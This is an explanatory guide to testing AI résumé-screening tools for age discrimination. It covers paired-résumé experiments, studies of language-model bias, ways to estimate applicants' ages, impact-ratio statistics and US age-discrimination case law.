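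In *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, a field experiment with human employers, Neumark, Burn and Button (2019) gave some older applicants the same experience as the young ones and others a work history in keeping with their age. Earlier experiments had mostly given older and younger applicants equal experience, which could exaggerate discrimination, because an employer may see a 65-year-old with ten years of relevant work as a weak candidate.

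With software, the tester can go further and try every combination. The scores below are invented, for an accounting job in 2026.

| | BA, 2014 | BA, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years of experience | 78 | 73 |
| 30 years of experience | 82 | 79 |

An ordinary 34-year-old, with the newer degree and ten years of experience, scores 78. An ordinary 54-year-old, with the older degree and thirty years, scores 79. The older degree lowers the score by 5 points among résumés with ten years of experience and by 3 points among those with thirty. But the longer career adds 4 to 6 points, so a tester who compared only these two applicants would miss the penalty and conclude that the tool slightly favours older applicants.

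Even the full table does not isolate age perfectly. The résumé with a 1994 degree and ten years of experience has about twenty years missing, so part of its 5-point loss may be a penalty for the gap. The résumé with a 2014 degree and thirty years of experience describes someone who studied in mid-career and is not young either, so the 3 points may reflect the date of the degree more than the person's age. Still, the tester learns that the degree date affects the score and that added experience masks the effect.

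Neumark, Burn and Button also accounted for what recruiters can't learn from a résumé. Older people have had longer for their training and careers to diverge, so a recruiter may think an older applicant is more likely to turn out much better or much worse than the résumé suggests. If the invented résumés are too weak for the job, only applicants who might be much better than their résumés have a chance, and older applicants will get some calls for that reason alone. This would hide discrimination, while very strong résumés would exaggerate it. The researchers varied the skills on their résumés, measured how callbacks responded, and used this to estimate and remove the effect.

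A tester who can see a tool's scores mostly avoids this problem. A tester who sees only pass or fail faces a simpler version of it, because a résumé far above the cut-off will pass whatever year is on it. That tester should use résumés of several quality levels, including many near the cut-off.

### Human recruiters

Neumark, Burn and Button sent more than 40,000 applications to over 13,000 job openings in 12 American cities. The invented applicants were about 30, 50 or 65, which employers could infer from their high school graduation year. They applied for work as administrative assistants, shop assistants, security guards and janitors.

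Among women applying for administrative jobs, 14.4% of the youngest group got a callback, compared with 10.3% of those around 50 and 7.6% of those around 65. In sales, the oldest women got 36% fewer callbacks than the youngest women, and the oldest men got about 30% fewer than the youngest men. After the corrections described above, the evidence of discrimination remained strong for older women but was considerably weaker for older men. None of these jobs is much like accountancy, so the numbers are a benchmark for human behaviour but can't be used to forecast callback rates in a particular profession.

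Neumark (2020), in *Age Discrimination in Hiring*, compared a hiring procedure that revealed applicants' ages from the start with one that initially hid them. The data came from an age discrimination lawsuit, according to The Register's *Having trouble finding a job in your 40s?* (2020). When the people hiring learned an applicant's age along with everything else, older applicants got far fewer job offers. When they chose whom to interview from detailed online applications that did not reveal age, older applicants were no less likely than expected to get an interview. But the interviews were in person, and older applicants still got far fewer offers afterwards.

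This result is fairly encouraging about hiding age during screening, but it also shows why hiding age only at that stage, or using a fair screener, does not guarantee fair hiring. However, these were real applicants, not matched pairs, so the interviewers may have reacted to something else that differs with age. In the journal version, Neumark (2024) calls the combined evidence "consistent with" age discrimination, while the working paper's wording was "strongly consistent". The online applications also seem to have hidden age effectively, which a résumé listing "BA, 1994" does not.

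### Language models and older applicants

Most tests of language models as recruiters vary race or gender. Gao and colleagues held age constant, and Wen and colleagues list it as a topic for future research. The best-known result on age, reported in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), does not come from a paired test.

In June 2024, researchers had GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, most of them for applicants with one of 16 male or female names. The names were similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggested. The model made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, with degrees 1.3 years more recent and 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. The researchers then had the model score each résumé from 1 to 100.

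Older applicants scored higher. After controlling for name and occupation, each extra year of age was associated with about 0.04 more points, so a 55-year-old would score about one point higher than a 30-year-old on average. Scores rose more with age for men than for women. Older men scored highest, although young women scored above young men.

This result does not rule out that language models mark older applicants down, because the model had invented careers to match the ages and the regression did not control for experience. The comparison is like the one between the 78 and the 79 in the table above. A one-point advantage for someone with 25 more years of experience could mean that age has no effect on the score and experience raises it slightly, or that experience raises it a lot and age cancels most of the gain. The study was mainly about gender, and it is good evidence that the model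 links age and gender, but it does not show how the accountant's score would change if she changed her graduation year.

The experiment in *Monocultural Biases* (2026) is closer to a paired test. The researchers altered an applicant's résumé to signal, for example, an older White man. They then compared language models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. When models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, post-training shifted the effect of age on the rating by −0.075 points, which seems to mean that it made the models very slightly less favourable to the older version. In the main experiment, where models compared two applicants, the shift was −3.8%. Both figures measure only the change after post-training, so they do not show whether the finished models preferred younger applicants overall.

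A bias this small could still matter if many models share it. Post-training also made the models' demographic biases more alike. The researchers were mostly interested in systemic exclusion, in which every model rejects the same applicant. Suppose five employers use five different tools, each of which rejects half its applicants. About 3% of people will get five rejections if the tools' decisions are independent, compared with 50% if the tools always agree.

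With the single-applicant ratings, systemic exclusion rates ranged from 0.4% to 0.9% across demographic groups before post-training and from 47% to 55% after it. Most of the rise was common to all groups, but the differences between them followed age, and the 8-point spread after post-training is far larger than one would expect from a shift of 0.075 points.

### Why a model's opinion of older workers says little

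Asking a model directly about older workers is much easier than testing it with matched résumés. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *BiasLab* with ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, in 12 languages. They used the statement "Organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers" and a second version with "younger" and "older" swapped. The models could agree or disagree, mildly or strongly, and the researchers scored the answers from −2 to +2.

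Nine of the ten models favored older workers. The study's abstract counts all ten, but MiMo V2 Flash favored younger workers very slightly, a difference that could easily be chance. Age produced the weakest preference of the six topics in the study.

It is also generous to say that the models "leaned toward older workers". Guey and colleagues write that the models agreed with the statement favouring older workers, though less strongly than they disagreed with the one favouring younger workers. That appears inconsistent with their own numbers. Each model's overall score is the average of its scores on the two statements, which fits their formula only if they had already reversed the sign of the score on the statement favouring older workers. A positive score on that statement therefore means disagreement. GPT-5.2 averaged −1.47 on the statement favouring younger workers and 0.91 on the one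 favouring older workers, which becomes −0.91 when the sign is restored, so it disagreed with both.

Seven of the others did too. Gemini 3 Flash was about neutral on the statement favouring older workers, and only Llama 4 Maverick agreed with it. For most of these models, the preference amounts to rejecting one generalisation more firmly than its opposite.

Even a clear preference among statements about age would be weak evidence of how a model scores résumés. The statements mention age openly, and developers train models to be careful with sweeping claims about protected groups, whereas a résumé only hints at age and the model has to score it for a particular job. A model can reject the claim that younger workers are better and still give less credit for work done in 1998.

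All ten models' answers also leaned toward the view that a candidate with a career gap performs as well as one without, with GPT-5.2 averaging 1.78 out of 2. Those answers don't show an employer whether a gap lowers a résumé's score. Testing that takes one matched pair of résumés per posting and little more effort than the questionnaire.

### A result for one model may not hold for the next

Paired tests measure the right thing, but their results can go out of date quickly. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points, more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most of the later models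 favoured women.

Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White-sounding names to 0.61 points in favour of Black-sounding names with GPT-4o-mini in 2024, and then to no clear gap with GPT-5.4-mini in March 2026. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training are the likely reason, though they did not test this. The comparison includes only one model from 2023, so the evidence for the earlier pattern comes from a single model. The variation among later models is better established, and it can be large within one family. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black-sounding names by 3 points, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, showed almost no gap.

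Age bias may not have followed the same path, because developers have had years of published tests on race and gender to correct against and far fewer on age. An employer still needs to repeat the test for age bias each time the vendor changes its model or rewrites its prompt, since either change makes it a different tool. Guilbeault and colleagues' result, for example, describes GPT-4o mini in June 2024.

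### Whether the tool can recognise a better candidate

A tool might show no age effect because it barely responds to any differences between résumés. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether language models can pick the better of two candidates when the right answer is known. They took real job descriptions, generated a résumé that met every requirement, and removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. The models could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

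When one candidate had three more qualifications than the other, most models chose the better candidate more than 95% of the time. When the difference was only one qualification, GPT-5 was right in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés, Claude Sonnet 4 in 87% to 93%, and GPT-4o-mini in 50% to 59%. Most errors were refusals to choose. For the typical model, the weaker candidate was chosen in only 7% of errors. Results were somewhat worse on real résumés from an online forum.

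A screener that refuses to choose between two résumés makes a fairly harmless error in an experiment. But a recruiter with 400 applications and time to read 50 needs a ranking, so the tool will have to put someone first. An older applicant whose advantage is one extra certificate may get no benefit from that certificate. This is bad luck rather than age bias, because a younger applicant with the same certificate would fare no better.

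A model could be accurate and still favor some groups. When Castleman and colleagues made models choose from equally qualified candidates, several picked White men least often. Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate model overall, was among the models that showed clear differences between groups, while GPT-5 showed hardly any. The study tested race and gender but not age.

Their method is still useful for testing age discrimination because it gives the effect of a date something to be compared with. Suppose that removing a required skill from the accountant's résumé lowers her score by 6 points, and changing her degree from 2014 to 1994 lowers it by 3. Making the degree twenty years older then has half the effect of removing a required skill, a comparison that means much more to an employer than "3 points". If removing the skill doesn't change the score, finding that the date has no effect isn't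 reassuring.

### From a changed score to a real applicant pool

If a tester randomly varies one detail on a résumé and the score changes more than it does when only the formatting changes, she knows the detail caused the difference. Statistics from real applicants rarely show cause so clearly. But she can't tell from the test how many older applicants the tool has rejected, because the same score penalty can lead to few rejections or many.

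Suppose a tool's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the tool deducts 3 points for an old graduation date. A cut-off that passes 20% of younger applicants will pass about 13% of equally good older ones, and a cut-off that passes 80% of younger applicants will pass about 71% of the older ones. The same penalty therefore removes more than a third of the older applicants who would otherwise have passed the stricter cut-off, but only about an eighth of those who would have passed the more lenient one.

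The result also depends on who applies and what they write. If half the older applicants leave their dates off, the pass rate in the stricter case rises from 13% to about 16%. If older applicants' experience adds an average of 3 points to their scores, the two groups pass at the same rate, even though an old date still lowers an applicant's score by 3 points.

A tool can also show no response to any age clue and still pass fewer older people, for instance because fewer of them list a skill the posting requires. Invented résumés cannot reveal this gap because the tester chooses the invented applicants' skills. Finding it requires real applicants' results and ages.

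## How to find applicants' ages when the tool did not record them

An employer that keeps applicants' ages away from its screening tool often has no other record of them, so nobody can check how the tool treats older people. The employer can also cite this lack of records in its defence. When the EEOC accused the restaurant chain Texas Roadhouse of refusing to hire older servers, hosts and bartenders, an opinion piece in Nation's Restaurant News presented the company's side, saying that the chain does not ask applicants their age and "never even knew the ages" of the people it supposedly excluded.

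The ages of the people Texas Roadhouse hired were easier to establish. In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Texas Roadhouse, Inc.* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts noted that the chain made 181,583 hires for the jobs at issue from 2007 to 2014, and that 1.62% of them were over 40. But that figure means little without the share of applicants who were over 40, and the application records for most of those years were incomplete.

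The EEOC's expert therefore compared the hires with census figures on people already doing similar work near each restaurant, as well as with the applications that survived. The census figures were a poor guide. For 2014, the one year with complete application data, they implied that about 18% of applicants were 40 or over, while the real figure was 3.7%. If 18% of applicants are older and 1.62% of hires are, older applicants get hired at less than a tenth of the younger applicants' rate. If 3.7% are older, they get hired at 43% of it. (This sets eight years of hires against one year of applicants, so it only illustrates the size of the error.)

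The court let the EEOC use the census comparison anyway. It reasoned that other years might have differed from 2014, and that banning imperfect substitutes would defeat statistical claims whenever a company had lost or destroyed its applicant data. The EEOC's expert also found too few older hires when he used the surviving applications, though the company's expert disputed his methods.

### Where real ages can be found

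Real ages are better than a benchmark, and there are several places to look for them.

| Source | Whom it covers | Main weakness | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | Applicants who choose to answer | People who fear age bias may skip it | The employer, or a vendor acting for it |
| Payroll and background checks | Hires, and some finalists | Leaves out nearly everyone the tool rejected | The employer, the EEOC, or the other side in a lawsuit |
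| Voter files and consumer databases | Registered voters, or people a data broker tracks | Wrong matches between people with similar names | Anyone with names and addresses, subject to state law and the broker's terms |
| Sworn statements in a lawsuit | People who join, all of them 40 or over | No younger applicants to compare them with | The parties |
| Graduation year | Applicants who list one | Late graduates look young | Anyone with the résumés |
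| First name | Almost everyone | Only a rough guide | Anyone with the names |

The simplest option is to survey the applicants, and a low response rate is less of a problem than it seems. Suppose the tool advances 180 of 600 applicants under 40 (30%) and 88 of 400 applicants aged 40 or over (22%). The impact ratio, which is the older group's selection rate divided by the younger group's, is 0.73. If 80% of the younger applicants answer the survey but only half of the older ones do, the ratio among respondents is still about 0.73, as long as the tool advanced respondents and non-respondents in each age group at the same rate.

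If an employer waits to ask applicants their ages until they know their results, those who advanced and those who didn't will usually answer at different rates. Suppose 80% of the people who advanced answer, and 40% of those who didn't, regardless of age. If the true selection rates are 30% for younger applicants and 22% for older ones, the survey will show 46% and 36%, and the ratio will rise from 0.73 to 0.78. It is better to ask everyone when they apply. Some states, including Connecticut and Colorado, restrict questions about age on an initial application, so the survey should be separate and its answers stored where recruiters can't see them.

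Payroll records give exact birth dates, but only for people who were hired. They can show that a workforce is young, but not whether the screening tool, the interviewers or the applicant pool is the reason.

Linking applicants to outside records can cover many more of the rejected applicants. The auditor matches names and addresses to a voter file, which in many states lists a birth date or birth year, or pays a data broker to do the matching. Fathers and sons who share a name and address are a well-known source of wrong matches, which put the age off by a generation. Non-citizens don't appear in voter files, and young people are less likely to be registered. Linkage is also the most intrusive method, because the applicants never agreed to it. An auditor can limit the intrusion by having an outside firm do the matching and return only whether each person was 40 or over.

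That note should refer to the day the person applied. Someone who is 44 in 2026 was 38 in 2020, so the ADEA did not protect them then.

People who join a lawsuit can swear to their ages, but usually only a few of those eligible join. In *Heath v. Google LLC* (2018), an ADEA case about engineering jobs, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that 4,270 people received notice of the collective action and 265 (about 6%) joined. Everyone who joined was 40 or over and had been rejected by Google, so an auditor could not calculate a selection rate for any age group from their statements. An auditor can still use their ages to check how accurately another method estimates age, but only for people 40 or over.

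Getting the records is often harder than choosing among them. The EEOC can investigate on a large scale. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, reports that the agency went through tens of thousands of applications in its age case against the restaurant chain Seasons 52. Private plaintiffs have to fight for each set of data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 2026 order in the Mobley case, where the data exchanged so far contain no ages. The judge found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain them on demand. Meanwhile, some of the companies the plaintiffs had subpoenaed were telling them to ask Workday.

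The judge also refused the plaintiffs access to Workday's own bias-testing data, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She treated a request for applicants' names as moot, since the plaintiffs had said in their subpoenas that they didn't need them. Leaving out names protects applicants' privacy, but it also prevents anyone from matching applicants to a voter file unless they do it before the names are removed.

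### Estimating age from the résumé

If nobody has applicants' actual ages, the auditor can estimate them. Google did not have applicants' birth dates, and Computerworld reported that the two sides would probably use graduation years and employment dates to work out who should receive notice. According to Top Class Actions, Google argued that there were too many applications to identify the older applicants reliably.

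The usual method is to estimate an applicant's birth year by subtracting 22 from the year of their bachelor's degree, which works for the accountant. The estimate will be wrong for many other applicants, but that matters only if it puts them on the wrong side of 40. Suppose ages centre on 40 with a standard deviation of 12 years, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 years, as in the earlier example of inherited penalties. The estimates would then put about 13% of applicants in the wrong group, most of them within a few years of 40.

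Errors like these can hide a disparity. Suppose that, among the same 1,000 applicants, the auditor misclassifies a random 15% of each group.

| | Labelled under 40 | Labelled 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Truly under 40 | 510 | 90 |
| Truly 40 or over | 60 | 340 |
| Total | 570 | 430 |
| Selection rate | 29.2% | 23.7% |

The impact ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.81, although the tool has treated everybody exactly as before. The new ratio passes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. In this example, an error rate of about 13% is enough to raise the ratio to 0.8.

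The auditor can correct for this if she learns the true ages of a random sample of people in each column. She would find that 89.5% of the people labelled under 40 are actually under 40, compared with 20.9% of the people labelled 40 or over. The difference between these shares is 68.6 percentage points, whereas perfect labels would make it 100. Dividing the observed 5.5-point gap in selection rates by 0.686 gives the true gap of 8 points.

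Estimating applicants' ages works only if the errors are unrelated to the tool's decisions. If the tool's penalty grows steadily with age, errors concentrated among people near 40 do somewhat less harm than random ones, because the tool treats a 39-year-old and a 41-year-old much alike. The problem is more serious when the tool and the auditor rely on the same line of the résumé.

### When the tool penalises the clue the auditor uses

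Suppose graduation year is the only age-related information that affects the tool's decisions. The tool advances 30% of people with recent degrees and 22% of people with old ones. All 600 younger applicants have recent degrees. So do 100 of the 400 older applicants, because those 100 went to college in their thirties or later.

Suppose a hiring tool advances 30% of younger applicants, and 100 of the 400 older applicants graduated late. The tool can't distinguish those 100 from the younger applicants, so it advances 30 of them. It also advances 66 of the other 300 older applicants. The true selection rate for older applicants is 96 out of 400, or 24%, and the impact ratio, which is their rate divided by the younger applicants' rate, is 0.80. But an auditor who estimates age from graduation year counts the late graduates as young, so she compares 22% with 30% and reports a ratio of 0.73.

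Her estimate is circular because she sorted applicants by the age of their degrees, which is the detail the tool penalises. She measured how the tool treats old degrees and reported it as the effect on older people. In this case, that makes a tool that just meets the four-fifths rule appear to fail it.

Checking her estimates against real ages would reveal the 100 late graduates, but the correction in the previous section would not fix the result. It assumes that late graduates fare like other older applicants, but the tool treats them like young applicants.

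### What lenders learned from estimating race

Lenders have had the same problem with race for years. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that American companies offering car loans and credit cards must not discriminate by race but generally can't require applicants to state it. Regulators therefore estimated race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address. Census data show how common each surname and neighbourhood is among people of each race. BISG multiplies these figures, assuming that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each race.

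An auditor could use the same arithmetic for age. In the pool above, the 700 applicants with recent degrees include 100 who are 40 or over, so the odds that one of them is 40 or over are 1 to 6. If that applicant is called Jennifer, and the name is six times as common among the older applicants as among the younger ones, the odds become 6 to 6, or an even chance. This assumes that, within each age group, first names are unrelated to having a recent degree, which is probably close enough to true.

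BISG helped support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and critics then argued that it overstated racial gaps. Chen and colleagues show how that can happen, using an invented lender that serves two neighbourhoods. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has 30 and 70. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. If a regulator assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood, the estimated gap is 100 points.

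The mistake comes from turning a probability into a definite label. Chen and colleagues propose keeping the probability as a weight, so that each person in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of an advantaged applicant and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one. The estimated rates are then 70% and 30%, which is correct.

Weighting also corrects the circular age estimate. Each applicant with a recent degree counts as one-seventh of an older person, so this group contributes 100 older applicants, 30 of whom advance. With the 300 applicants who have old degrees added, 96 of 400 older applicants advance, as before, and the ratio is again 0.80.

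Chen and colleagues then tried both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' self-reported race. They estimated race from the neighbourhood alone. Definite labels generally overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and the overstatement tended to grow as they required more certainty for a label. Requiring more certainty also meant dropping more people. A 90% cut-off left 63% of applicants unclassified.

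An auditor estimating ages might similarly drop everyone who seems to be between 35 and 45. The remaining people would be easier to label, but she would be comparing recent graduates with people who graduated decades ago. If the tool's penalty grows with each year since graduation, the gap in results between these two groups will be larger than the gap between everyone under 40 and everyone over it.

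The weighted method had the opposite problem: it understated the racial gaps in the mortgage data. In most neighbourhoods, lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, but an estimate based only on neighbourhood gives all of them the same weight. Estimating age from first names would cause the same problem if the tool used graduation years. The tool would advance younger applicants named Jennifer more often than older ones, but they would all get the same weight, so the method would understate the age gap.

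Chen and colleagues prove that weighting gives the right answer, with enough data, if people with the same clues have the same chance of approval whatever their race. This is automatically true of a tool's own decisions if the estimate uses everything the tool receives. The best age estimate for an audit is therefore the second model described earlier, which predicts age from exactly the tool's inputs, provided it gives each applicant a probability of being 40 or over. The probabilities must be accurate for the people who applied, so the auditor still needs real ages for some of them. The result covers only the tool's decisions, not a recruiter's, because a recruiter who has met the applicant on a video call knows things that the model doesn't.

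### Estimating shares instead of individual ages

*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses quantification, which estimates what share of a sample belongs to a group without having to decide which individuals do. In the first example, 88 of the 268 people who advanced were 40 or over, as were 312 of the 732 who didn't. If an auditor can estimate those two shares, 33% and 43%, she can calculate that the tool selected 22% of applicants 40 or over and 30% of younger ones. This better protects applicants' privacy because she never needs a list of names and ages.

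Sometimes the decisions are in one dataset and the ages in another, with no way to match individuals. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) finds every combination of the two that fits the known totals, which gives the auditor a range instead of a single estimate. It also notes that guessing individuals' attributes often introduces bias and raises legal concerns. New York City's rules on hiring-tool audits, for instance, do not accept inferred demographic data.

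The range of possible impact ratios can be very wide. Suppose the auditor knows that the tool advanced 210 of the 700 people with recent degrees, and knows from a separate anonymous survey that 100 of the 700 were 40 or over. Anywhere from none to all of those 100 may have advanced, so the impact ratio could be anything from 0.47 to 2.26. If only 10 of the 400 older applicants had recent degrees, and the selection rates by degree date were the same, the range would be about 0.70 to 0.83, which still includes values above and below the four-fifths line.

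The auditor could narrow either range to a single figure by learning the ages of the people with recent degrees who advanced. The wider range involves only 210 such people, and the employer is already in touch with all of them.

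## How to measure whether older applicants are passed over

An auditor who has the tool's results and the applicants' ages can calculate selection rates in a few minutes, but the rates depend on which applicants she counts, which stage of hiring she examines, what she treats as passing, and how she groups people by age. She should make all four choices before seeing any results, because otherwise she could easily end up choosing whatever shows what she expected.

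### Whom and what to count

In the survey example, the tool advances 180 of 600 applicants under 40 (30%) and 88 of 400 aged 40 or over (22%). These counts include everyone who applied. The employer may reasonably object that some applicants lacked a licence the job requires, and that no tool should advance them. Leaving them out can narrow or widen the gap. If the tool advances only licence-holders, and 450 of the younger applicants and 220 of the older ones have the licence, then 40% of the licence-holders in each group advance and the gap disappears. If 360 of the younger applicants and 320 of the older ones have it, the rates are 50% and 27.5%, a much wider gap than in the full pool.

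The definition of "qualified" has to be separate from the screening being tested. If the employer defines it as having three to seven years of experience, or as getting at least a B from the tool, the definition already excludes many of the older applicants whose treatment is in question.

She also has to decide whether to count people or applications. Someone who applies for 40 jobs through the same software appears in the data 40 times, and the tool may well treat most of those applications alike. Standard significance tests assume every row is independent, so they overstate how much evidence 40 similar rows provide. One solution is to resample people rather than applications, much as Gao and colleagues resampled whole postings in their test of names.

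The right place to measure is the step where the tool acts. Suppose recruiters interview everyone the tool advances, then hire 33 of the 180 younger people and 22 of the 88 older ones. If 5.5% of applicants in each age group get a job, comparing applicants with hires shows no gap, even though the tool advanced older applicants less often. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 race case, Black employees had failed a state agency's written test more often, but the agency argued in its defence that it had promoted them at a higher rate overall. The Supreme Court rejected this "bottom-line" defence because the law protects individuals, and the people who failed the test gained nothing from other people's promotions. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit later applied the same reasoning to age in *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2017).

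If the tool rejects people outright, its decisions show who passed. If it produces scores or grades, the auditor should use the cut-off recruiters actually use, such as the top 50 for a posting if they read only 50. Anzenberg and colleagues used each model's median score instead. This makes different models comparable, but it passes about half the applicants, which is usually more than a recruiter with 400 applications wants to read.

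The cut-off also affects the size of the gap. In the earlier example of a 3-point penalty, the impact ratio is 0.76 if the cut-off lets through half of the younger applicants, but 0.63 if it lets through only 20% of them. An audit at the median can therefore understate the disadvantage to older applicants for popular jobs.

The next few calculations split the applicant pool at age 40 to match the ADEA. This split can hide harm to the oldest applicants.

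### The impact ratio and significance tests

If p₁ is the younger group's selection rate and p₂ is the older group's, then:

impact ratio = p₂ / p₁ = 22% / 30% = 0.73

This measures how large the gap is but not whether luck could explain it. For that, the auditor can use the two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap by its standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

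z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of younger and older applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, 268 out of 1,000, or 26.8%. The standard error is √[0.268 × 0.732 × (1/600 + 1/400)], or 0.0286, so z is 0.08/0.0286, about 2.8. If the tool treated the two groups alike, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur one time in twenty, and a z beyond 2.8 about one time in 200. These figures assume that everyone's age is correct. Random errors in the ages would usually shrink the measured gap.

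The ratio has a margin of error. Anzenberg and colleagues calculated it with the Katz method, which uses the logarithm of the ratio. The standard error of that logarithm is √[(1 − p₁)/x₁ + (1 − p₂)/x₂], where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who advanced and x₁ and x₂ are the numbers who did. For this pool, the 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.92, so the auditor can be fairly confident that older applicants advanced at a lower rate, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8. In the study itself, the lowest ratio between racial groups for the language model Deepseek R1 was 0.809. The researchers described this as just above the four-fifths threshold, but the margin of error was 0.040 either way, so the true ratio could be below it.

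The z-test uses an approximation that is unreliable when the numbers are small. A common rule is to use Fisher's exact test instead if chance alone would put fewer than five people in any of the four cells (younger and older, advanced and not). Suppose 5 of 12 younger applicants advance and none of 8 older ones do. The z-test gives 2.1, and a result at least this extreme would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time, so the gap looks significant.

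Fisher's test counts the possibilities instead. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 people from 20, and 792 of them include only younger people. Another 56 include only older people, an even less likely result in the opposite direction. Together these are 848/15,504, or 5.5%, just over the usual 5% limit. The exact figure is better to report, but 20 applicants are too few to support a firm conclusion about a tool.

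With enough applicants, almost any gap becomes statistically significant. If a vendor advances 30.0% of 60,000 younger applicants and 29.4% of 40,000 older ones, z is about 2.0 and the impact ratio is 0.98. At the younger group's rate, about 240 more older applicants would have advanced. That matters to those people, but the gap is much too small to suggest that the tool is shutting older people out.

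At a small employer, by contrast, a significance test can easily miss a real difference. If 18 of 60 younger applicants and 9 of 40 older ones advance, the ratio is 0.75 but z is only 0.8. Even if the tool's true rates are 30% and 22%, a test on 100 applicants has about a 14% chance of producing a significant result, compared with 80% for a test on 1,000. A nonsignificant result at a small employer is therefore weak evidence that the tool is fair.

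The Third Circuit requires a "significant" disparity in an age case but has never adopted a uniform rule for what that means, so no single number is decisive in court. It makes sense to report the rates, the ratio with its margin of error, and the z-test together.

### A four-fifths rule that never covered age

The original pool fails the four-fifths rule, since 0.73 is below 0.8. The rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. If the selection rate for "any race, sex, or ethnic group" is less than four-fifths of the highest rate among the groups, the agencies generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact, another term for disparate impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

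The four-fifths rule is strict when few applicants are selected and lenient when most are. Selection rates of 2% and 1.5% fail the rule, with a ratio of 0.75. Rates of 95% and 77% pass, with a ratio of 0.81, although the tool rejects 23% of one group and only 5% of the other.

The Guidelines do not cover age. In the 2016 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, their stated purpose is to help employers comply with federal bans on discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and their paragraph on limitations excludes employers' duties under the ADEA. Auditors who apply the four-fifths rule to age are therefore borrowing it from guidelines written for other kinds of discrimination. That is fine as a convention, as long as nobody treats a ratio of 0.79 as proof of a violation or 0.81 as proof of compliance.

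The rule's future is in doubt even for race and sex. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, declared the Guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin.) The office's main objection was that employers will start making decisions by race to avoid liability for unequal results. The opinion does not have the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), so employers can still face disparate impact suits under Title VII.

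Agencies have since begun to drop the Guidelines. The government's personnel office removed them from its hiring regulations effective July 31, according to the law firm NT Lakis in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. The rescission is one of ten actions on the EEOC's regulatory agenda, which the National Law Review described as a statement of intent and not a change in existing law. There was no news of a final rule by early December. Rescission would not change the ADEA, but people who measure age disparities would be borrowing a threshold from guidelines the EEOC had abandoned.

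### When people in their forties hide what happens to people over 50

Suppose the tool produces these results instead:

| Age | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| 40–49 | 250 | 85 | 34% |
| 50 or over | 150 | 21 | 14% |
| Everyone 40 or over | 400 | 106 | 26.5% |

For everyone aged 40 or over, the impact ratio is 0.88 and z is about 1.2, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule and the gap is not statistically significant. But applicants aged 50 or over, a group that would include the 54-year-old accountant, advance at a rate of 14%, less than half the under-40 rate (impact ratio 0.47, z about 4.0). Combining the two older groups hides most of this harm because people in their forties advance slightly more often than the under-40s. A tool could produce this pattern by giving credit for up to twenty years of experience while marking down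 degrees from before 1998.

Courts disagree about whether people over 50 can base a disparate impact claim on figures like these. In the Karlo case, Pittsburgh Glass Works laid off about a hundred salaried employees in March 2009. The plaintiffs were all over 50, and their expert planned to testify that employees over 45, over 50 and over 55 were more likely to lose their jobs than younger ones. The trial court held that the ADEA did not allow a claim limited to people over 50, but the Third Circuit reversed that ruling.

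The Third Circuit's main reason was the wording of the ADEA, which forbids harming someone "because of such individual's age", not because they are over 40. The court thought the 40-year line determines whom the law protects but does not define the discrimination it forbids. In a 1996 case about a 56-year-old whose employer replaced him with a younger man, the Supreme Court had called it "utterly irrelevant" that the younger man was also over 40. The judges also thought that requiring an average across everyone over 40 would protect the oldest workers least, because the group would include more people younger than them, who would dilute the figures.

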